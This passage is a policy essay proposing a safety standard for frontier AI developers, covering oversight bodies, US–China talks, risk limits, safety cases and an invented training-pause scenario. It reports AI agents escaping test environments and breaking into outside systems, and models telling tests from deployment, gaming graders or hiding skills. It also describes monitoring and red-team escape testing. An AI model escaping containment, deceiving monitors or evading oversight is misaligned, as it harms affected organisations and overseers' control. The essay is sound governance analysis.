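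AI's hazards are also harder to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count unplanned shutdowns and measure workers' radiation doses, and they know from decades of experience which faults come before an accident. AI evaluators don't yet have agreed tests, so a new body might certify only that each developer has a safety process, as Responsible Care's auditors did for chemical companies.

Some failures, such as agents escaping from a test environment, are easier to check. Engineers could count the escapes, measure how long the developer takes to notice them, and try to break out themselves. Developers already have selfish reasons to fix these failures, so peer inspection might achieve the most here. The record on pollution suggests that peer inspection would do less to reduce harm to people who cannot sue or trace the harm to a developer.

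No American agency can stop an AI developer's training run the way the NRC can shut down a reactor. Without government oversight, the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would be closer to the original Responsible Care than to FINRA. It would also have trouble punishing members by itself. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry association can impose, and a developer expelled by its competitors could sue them.

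The EU's AI Office and state attorneys general could fill part of the gap. If the companies agreed in advance that their standards body would report persistent offenders to these authorities, that body would gain some of the leverage that INPO gets from the NRC. INPO's members know it can use this leverage, although it rarely has.

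## Who has to take part

Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, but insurers and a government regulator give those inspections much of their force. AI developers would need similar outside support, as well as information that only outsiders have.

| Party | What it knows or controls that others don't | What it is likely to want | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their models and training records, and the ability to stop a training run | Rules that bind rivals too, and protection for secrets | Nobody can put the safeguards in place |
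| Their employees | Whether the company follows its own rules from day to day | Safe work, job security and valuable shares | Violations stay hidden for longer |
| Suppliers of chips and cloud computing | Who is using how much computing power | Sales and loyal customers | A large secret training run is easier to hide |
| Companies that deploy models | How models fail in ordinary use | Reliable products and little liability | Rules cover only failures that appear in tests |
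| Government testing institutes | Classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers | Early access to models | Tests of the worst dangers rely on public information |
| Regulators | The power to demand evidence and punish | Clear duties and enough staff | Breaking a promise costs only reputation |
| Independent researchers | Findings that neither companies nor governments had to approve | Access and freedom to publish | Mistakes that developers and officials share go unchallenged |
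| Insurers | Claims from many companies | Losses they can predict | Careless companies pay no more than careful ones |
| Third parties exposed to harm | What a model did to their systems or their health | Warnings and compensation | Developers learn of harm late or never |
| The general public | Which risks it will accept in return for which benefits | Useful AI without disasters | Companies decide what is acceptable for everyone |

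A party can contribute without voting on the rules. For example, developers have to explain which tests are feasible, but if they also decide how much risk is acceptable, they are deciding for people who get none of the profit. Other parties have valuable knowledge but also have conflicts of interest or little reason to join.

Chip and cloud companies could check compliance with part of an agreement without seeing a developer's secrets. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At about 40% of its top speed, an H200 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, and a cloud company would be very unlikely to miss it. But the company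 would not see what the model had learned to do, and a developer could split the work between suppliers.

Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic, have invested in it, and build models of their own. Letting them cut off a rival on safety grounds would be risky. Suppliers could instead report large training runs to a regulator, which would decide whether to act.

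Insurers could charge careless companies higher premiums before anything goes wrong, but the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers have few past losses to base premiums on, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They are more likely to cover moderate harm, such as a break-in at another company, than a disaster that could bankrupt them too. Even for moderate harm, they would need incident data that developers mostly keep private.

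Victims can notice problems that developers miss. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models to fight off OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked them. The team used an open model from China instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A panel of only developers might have counted those refusals as a success. Delangue has a business interest in open models, which his platform hosts, but his account is a good reason to let likely targets help decide who may use a model's hacking abilities.

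Employees could also have a say before they have a reason to become whistleblowers. For example, they could elect a representative to the board committee that each company promised in the White House Accord. But many own shares, so they may lose money if their company delays a model.

### Who decides in existing bodies

| Body | Who decides | Who advises or has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Governments, researchers and civil society |
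| Partnership on AI | A board drawn from companies and nonprofits | Member organisations without a board seat |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes | Companies and outside researchers |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers under a chair | People nominated by governments, and reviewers from industry and civil society |

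Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum says it does not lobby. When it launched in 2023, it promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board with varied backgrounds and perspectives. A 2024 version of its mission page still mentioned a future advisory board, but the current page does not.

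Companies somewhat behind the leaders can join the Frontier Model Forum, because it counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. But the criteria in the Forum's *Membership* also required a company to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risk, and to support the Forum financially for at least three years. A capable developer without a published safety framework, such as Mistral, might therefore not qualify.

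The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, planned a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. Equal numbers did not guarantee equal influence, since companies give up little by sharing votes in a body whose decisions do not bind them. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 and said it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of member companies. Baidu, the only Chinese company in the Partnership, left the same year.

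The government institutes formed their network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and Kenya but not China. In an early exercise, three of the institutes tested the same Llama model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. If the network agrees on common methods, a regulator in one country could rely on tests done in another. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

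Governments and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The nominating countries it lists include China but not the United States. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text, so no government could delete a finding it disliked. This arrangement is easier for a scientific report that recommends no policies than for a standard, which governments would have to enforce.

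### Asking the public

None of these bodies gives ordinary people a vote. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules they would write for a chatbot. They chose participants to resemble the population in characteristics such as age and income. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own.

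The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each version. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

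The experiment shows that public input can produce rules specific enough for engineers to use. But Anthropic decided what to do with the results. It kept its own constitution for its products and later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise. The participants also voted on the statements without discussing them, so the exercise was more like a survey than a jury.

Chatbot behavior is also an easier subject than catastrophic risk. To help set a safety standard, participants would need to hear from experts who disagree, question them, and consider choices such as whether to delay a medical model by six months to reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack. Their answers could help a regulator decide how much risk to tolerate, but not whether a particular safeguard works.

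### Capture and vague wording

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. It can happen without bribery when regulators depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or come to see problems as the companies do. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers consider), and 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy.

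The meeting that set deadlines for the White House Accord was open to this kind of influence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists only officials and the six companies as participants. If no independent researcher or person likely to be harmed was there, nobody at the meeting had an obvious reason to ask for the auditors' reports to be made public.

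Experts also change jobs. Two people who worked on the SB 53 report by Ziosi and her colleagues later joined developers, and a third now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Banning such moves would deprive regulators of scarce expertise. Making officials wait before joining a company they oversaw would do less harm.

Regulatory capture can also make rules stricter, since large companies can afford costly tests that keep smaller ones out. Such a test may still be necessary if a model is dangerous enough. Regulators could charge developers according to their revenue and use the money to pay for tests, so that smaller companies would not have to skip the test or leave the market.

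Inviting everyone makes precise commitments harder to agree on. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. They recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no threshold and no duty to stop. If 30 parties each have a 90% chance of accepting a precise clause, and they decide independently, the chance that all accept it is about 4%. Drafters can raise that chance by weakening the clause, for example by replacing "must" with "should, where appropriate".

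The EU's code of practice avoided the worst of this problem, despite its many participants, because independent chairs wrote the text and did not need everyone's consent. A standard for AGI could use a similar method. The drafters would have to publish the comments they received and explain which they accepted, so that outsiders could check whether developers' requests succeeded more often than anyone else's.

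### What Chinese developers have promised

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. A Carnegie article cited by METR describes how these commitments mirror those made in Seoul. The Chinese commitments contain no clear counterpart to the Seoul signatories' promise to stop if a risk becomes intolerable.

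Chinese developers also face binding rules. Since 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, while American developers need no such permission. But much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content, so a model that passes could still help a novice make a weapon. An official Chinese framework published in 2025 covers loss of control, so the two countries share at least one concern.

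### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They resumed the discussions in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the New York discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

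Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the channel to be used.

The two governments also disagree about whether the dialogue should lead to global governance. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry called it an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two governments can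 still warn each other about escaped agents despite this disagreement.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they would advance the dialogue there. Its aims included sharing the best methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The meeting produced two announcements:

- Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that no details followed on what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them.
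- Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

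Press accounts of the trip describe the presidents' discussions but mention no separate working session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. The military understanding goes further than one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the 2024 understanding, but the public knows of the new one mainly through Bessent.

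The incident channel is the most promising part. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. China could mistake this for a government attack, and both countries would benefit from a quick explanation. A channel can provide one even if the two sides distrust each other, as long as the developer notices the escape. It would not help either country verify a limit on training, which would require inspectors or technical monitoring to reveal how each country uses its chips. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to restrict China's chip supply, and the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

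### States that host no frontier developer

Some countries without a frontier developer still have considerable power. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Gulf states host large data centres. Most other countries have little to offer or withhold except access to their markets, but AI can still harm them. According to California's suit, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

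Many of these countries worry about being left out. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China presents as a way to share AI. China launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

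If a safety agreement only restricts these countries, they have a reason to prefer China's organisation or to use weaker rules to attract developers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could offer computing power, help with testing models, and a place in the incident channel.

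### Could an agreement hold without China or open models?

Those who think an agreement can start without China point to American companies' lead. Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in making chips. Companies can use a lead to take more care, but each delay they agree to shortens it. Suppose, hypothetically, that American developers are eight months ahead and both sides produce a new generation of models every four months. If the Americans agree to add two months of testing to each generation, China catches up after two years. A single two-month pause would only reduce the lead to six months. China would take longer to catch up if it relied on copying American models, because it would have less to copy when the Americans slowed down.

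The opposing view is that no American company would keep to such an agreement as the lead shrank, and that Trump would not let one do so. This is a strong objection to a lasting limit on the pace of development, but not to audits or better monitoring, which take little time.

Misuse is harder to contain, because a criminal can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. Once people download an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use it or recall the copies. If open models reach a dangerous ability eight months after closed ones, safeguards on the closed models delay misuse by about eight months. The delay is useful if software companies use it to fix flaws and laboratories use it to improve their screening of orders for dangerous DNA. After that, an agreement that leaves out open-weight developers mainly inconveniences honest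 users.

Supporters of open models reply that openness lets outsiders inspect AI and defend against it, as Hugging Face did, and prevents a few companies from controlling it. One agreement can address both concerns if it leaves most open models alone and requires independent tests before a developer releases the weights of a model that might cross a severe threshold. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so this rule would need China's support to work for long.

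Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with something every government could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. China and the United States have already banned biological weapons by treaty, and neither gains if a terrorist group can use a downloaded model to make them. Agreeing to test models for this danger before release would therefore be a much smaller concession for either country than limiting the pace of development.

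## What the standard would have to require

An agreement to test before release whether models could help someone make biological weapons would leave the hardest questions open: which test results are too dangerous, who can hold a model back, and what happens to a developer that releases it anyway. A full standard needs about twelve clauses, each addressing a failure in an earlier scheme.

| Clause | What it would require | Earlier failure |
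|---|---|---|
| Scope | The rules apply to training, testing and internal use as well as release | In 2023 companies promised the White House red-teaming only for public releases |
| Risk limits | A maximum probability for each degree of harm | No published framework states how likely a catastrophe may be |
| Tests | Tests at set points in training, before internal use and before release | OpenAI finished some outside tests only after broad internal use |
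| Safeguards | A measurable standard of protection for each capability threshold | OpenAI's framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Model weights | Security that rises with capability, and that hired attackers test | Most White House signatories published no evidence that they protect weights |
| Stopping | Named people who can stop a run, and a rule on who can overrule them | Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and OpenAI's leadership can act without its safety advisers |
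| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents and near misses by a fixed deadline | Developers may not have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face under SB 53 |
| Audit | An outside auditor with access to internal records | OpenAI's four evaluators do not check whether it keeps its safety commitments |
| Publication | Public reports, with an outsider reviewing what the company removes | Companies can keep audits under the White House Accord private |
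| Staff | Protection for anyone at the company who reports a danger to a public authority | SB 53 covers only employees who work on severe risks |
| Amendment | Notice and reasons before anyone weakens a rule | xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation |
| Breach | Penalties larger than the gain, and the power to suspend a run | SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, and the Accord has none |

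### Models that nobody has released

Some faults appear only when people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

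OpenAI took this as support for deploying models gradually. That is a fair argument against requiring developers to find every fault before any employee uses a model. It also means tests are not enough, so the standard should treat internal use as a stage with its own approval and monitoring.

OpenAI wrote the following month that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and EU rules, applies its risk process to internally deployed models only "in some cases".

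The standard could require developers to forecast a model's abilities before training begins, then test the model at checkpoints during training, before employees use it for ordinary work, before release, and every six months after release. The checkpoints should depend on something a developer can't postpone, such as each doubling of the computing power used, so that a company can't avoid a test by calling its model experimental.

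### How aviation and nuclear power limit risk

Some older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each bring it down, so they divided by 100 and got one in a billion flight-hours for each failure.

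A designer has to show that the aircraft stays within the limit. Suppose a plane crashes only if three hydraulic systems all fail, and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), which just meets the limit. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts every pipe, they fail together about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as the limit allows.

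British nuclear regulation uses two limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Two limits could suit AI too, because a regulator could ban clearly intolerable risks before deciding exactly what level of risk is acceptable.

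### Why AI has few such limits

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, how many people would misuse it and how well the safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues found, for instance, that xAI sets a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage in its framework, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

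The main obstacle is that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of accidents that aviation regulators could count. Tests can fill some of this gap. If a safeguard stops all of *n* independent attacks, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 3,000 attacks, all stopped, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 billion to show a rate below one in a billion.

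Those tests also have to resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Copies of a model share its flaws, much as the three hydraulic systems shared a weak point. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who assumed that the agents behaved independently would have calculated the chance of that as close to zero.

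*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the risk of misuse. Researchers write scenarios, estimate the harm that would happen without AI, and use a model's test scores to estimate how much harm the model would add. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack one hospital a year, each successful attack costs $50 million, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%. The expected harm rises from $100 million to $300 million a year. If the standard allowed $100 million of additional harm, safeguards would have to prevent at least half of the increase.

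This method needs a reasonable estimate of every number, but the paper finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a limit. An average can also obscure the risk of a disaster, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people has the same expected harm as the certainty of killing 100. The standard should therefore limit the probability of each degree of harm separately.

Another difficulty is that developers often measure a model's risk against a baseline, such as the models already on the market. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, each looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's biological threshold, avoids this problem.

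Some developers defend thresholds without numbers. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in biological thresholds, points to a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. Microsoft is right that a precise number based on weak evidence can mislead. The standard could start by setting numerical thresholds where developers can count failures, such as escapes from test environments, and rely on expert judgement for biological weapons until the evidence improves.

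Developers would also have to agree on how to measure capability. In a proposal reported on 1 December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

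OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A shared limit would need tests that an auditor can repeat.

### A safety case before training continues

A developer that can't calculate a risk can still explain why it thinks the risk is low. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its 2024 sketches of such arguments, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

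To argue that the risk of an agent escaping from a test environment is low, a developer can say that the agent lacks the hacking skill, that containment and monitoring would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Stelling and colleagues list these as the usual kinds of argument. The first is hard to make for models that have found previously unknown flaws in software, so their developers have to rely on the other two.

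OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult. An account in Chinese by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

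1. The training team explains how it discourages bad behaviour, how containment limits what the model can reach, and how monitoring would catch anything that gets through.
2. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
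4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.
5. After a serious incident, OpenAI tells affected outsiders as soon as possible, investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

OpenAI would also store records of its agents' actions where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The software that grades a model's work would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which would make monitoring less useful.

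The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since filled part of this gap. In November it said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a list of risks may leave out the one that matters. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the problem. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that it be measurable, so OpenAI put a model's ability to hide its skills or undermine safeguards in a separate research category, for which it was still developing tests.

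Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because everyone who has one now is at the same level of management. He wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Developers could do this with little effort, and it would give them a warning before their containment failed.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. He objects that OpenAI instead assumes the training must happen and tries to minimise incidents. Mowshowitz would accept some damage if the developer could and did pay for it, but not if the damage could be unlimited. His test is more practical because an absolute guarantee is probably impossible, but it still requires a credible estimate of the worst case.

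Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. An AI company has an even stronger reason to conclude that its product is safe, because a failed safety case delays the release. An outside auditor should read both the safety case and any dissent from it.

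### Who can stop a run and who can restart it

Under the standard, any of several named officers could stop a training run, and the chief executive could not overrule them. Before the company could restart it, all of these officers and an independent board committee would have to agree, and a regulator would have two weeks to object. This would give one cautious officer a lot of power, so anyone who stops a run should have to give written reasons within a few days.

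It is harder to decide what should happen when a rival keeps going. OpenAI's framework makes an exception for this case, and the EU's code does not. A company that wants to continue has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are reckless, so a regulator should judge whether they are. The regulator could stop a reckless rival within its own jurisdiction. If the rival were abroad, the regulator could decide whether to grant an exception and publish its reasons.

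Incident reports need two deadlines. A developer could have 72 hours to report that a model broke into someone else's system, and 15 days to report a near miss, meaning an attempt that a safeguard stopped. Developers could report minor near misses as a monthly total, so that the serious ones are easier to notice. Both deadlines should run from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident, so that poor monitoring doesn't extend them.

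A company should be able to tighten a rule immediately. Before weakening one, it should give 30 days' public notice, and the weaker rule should not apply to a training run that has already begun. SB 53, by contrast, lets a company publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it.

### What existing technical standards supply

Standards bodies have already written general rules for managing AI, which cover some of this ground.

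| Standard | What it supplies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A voluntary method for assigning responsibility, identifying risks, measuring them and acting on them | A limit on risk, a duty to stop and an outside check |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | A management system that outsiders can certify, with defined roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a required level of safety |
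| European standards in preparation for the AI Act | Requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment | Most of what a frontier model needs, such as tests of weapons skills and containment during training |

NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Its 2024 guide to generative AI lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks, but does not set a limit on those risks either.

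An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a working management system. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, and its models broke into three organisations during tests the following year. Certification was never meant to rule out such break-ins. Responsible Care's certificates for chemical companies had the same weakness.

The European standards could have more legal force. A company that follows a standard recognised under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Developers of the most advanced models can rely on the code of practice until such a standard exists for their models. But work on the standards has so far concentrated on high-risk uses, and it has fallen behind schedule, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for those uses.

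Bengio and colleagues find that developers' frameworks do not fully align with international standards for risk management. OpenAI says ISO/IEC 42001 informs its approach. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI also wants international standards to define high-quality evidence and set a baseline for safeguards. The existing standards do not provide either of these for frontier developers.

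### A threshold crossed in mid-training

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, trains a model under these clauses in 2028. The standard sets the cyberattack threshold at 20 out of 100 attack tasks completed without human help.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Larkfield sends the regulator its safety case, with a forecast that the model will complete about 12 tasks, and starts training. |
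| 6 March | At a scheduled checkpoint the model completes 31 tasks. During the test an agent tries to reach the internet, and containment blocks it. The run pauses within an hour. |
| 7 March | Larkfield moves the weights to more secure storage and cuts the number of staff with access from 400 to 30. |
| 9 March | It tells the regulator that the model has crossed the threshold. |
| 20 March | It reports the attempted escape as a near miss, one day before the deadline. |
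| 3 April | Outside evaluators repeat the tests and count 34 successes. |
| 15 May | Hired attackers try 1,000 times to get an agent out unnoticed and succeed twice. Larkfield has to rebuild its monitoring. |
| 5 June | The attackers make 3,000 new attempts, and all of them fail. |
| 12 June | After answering a colleague's dissent, Larkfield gets the approval of its officers and board committee for a revised safety case. |
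| 26 June | The regulator has not objected, and training restarts. |
| 26 July | Larkfield publishes its report. The auditor has reviewed what it removed. |

The one-hour pause is based on OpenAI's current targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are supposed to pause the activity. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an hour would be a great improvement. An agent can still do a lot of damage in an hour, so containment has to hold until the activity is paused.

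The standard in this example requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 escape attempts would succeed unnoticed, so Larkfield needs 3,000 attempts in which none does. It needs more if the attackers mostly repeat the same few tricks, because the attempts are then not independent.

In late May a rival releases a similar model, and Larkfield's chief executive wants to resume training immediately. She cannot overrule the head of safety, but she can ask the regulator for an exception. The regulator refuses because it can require the rival to meet the same standard.

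If Larkfield had not met the standard by 6 September, six months after the pause, it would have had to cancel the run and either delete the weights or keep them in its most secure storage. Without a deadline, a company could keep a dangerous model on its servers for years and call the pause temporary.

Larkfield's pause lasts 112 days, more than twice as long as the six-week delay that InfoCom reports for Anthropic's training of new advanced models. If the pause costs Larkfield $600 million in profit and the regulator has an 80% chance of catching a secret restart, the fine would have to exceed $750 million to make cheating unprofitable. With a 20% chance, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion. A regulator that can also suspend the training run can take away much of what the company would gain by cheating.

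### Which clauses the parties accept

| Clause | Standing | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly agreed | The Accord's signatories accept controls during training, but some legal experts say the EU's AI Act covers only models on the market |
| Risk limits | Contested | SaferAI wants probabilities, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds |
| Tests | Broadly agreed | Developers differ on when to test and how hard |
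| Safeguards | Broadly agreed | All 12 published frameworks include them, but none sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse |
| Model weights | Broadly agreed for closed models | Anthropic will not commit alone to the strictest security, and supporters of open models want weights to be public |
| Stopping | Contested | Altman and Amodei favour shared limits, Trump and Zuckerberg oppose a joint slowdown, and Anthropic no longer promises in general to stop alone |
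| Incidents | Agreed for serious harm | The EU and three US states require reports, but differ on break-ins that injure nobody |
| Audit | Agreed in principle | The Accord's signatories promised outside checks, while the California Chamber of Commerce called the state's rules for auditors premature |
| Publication | Contested | Developers want to protect secrets, and three researchers whom OpenAI fired say its terms make it easy to hide things |
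| Staff | Broadly agreed | California protects only some employees |
| Amendment | Partly agreed | All 12 frameworks can change, but companies want to control their own text |
| Breach | Contested | Trump wants companies to police themselves, while OpenAI and Bill Gates want a federal law |

Agreement is widest on measures that a company can adopt without falling far behind its rivals. It is weakest on fixed limits, requirements to stop, and penalties, which burden companies the most and also matter most in a prisoner's dilemma.

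OpenAI's position is not settled. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and promises to support state legislation until Congress acts. But Altman and Brockman's later proposal for shared limits leaves open how to enforce them and what role governments would have.
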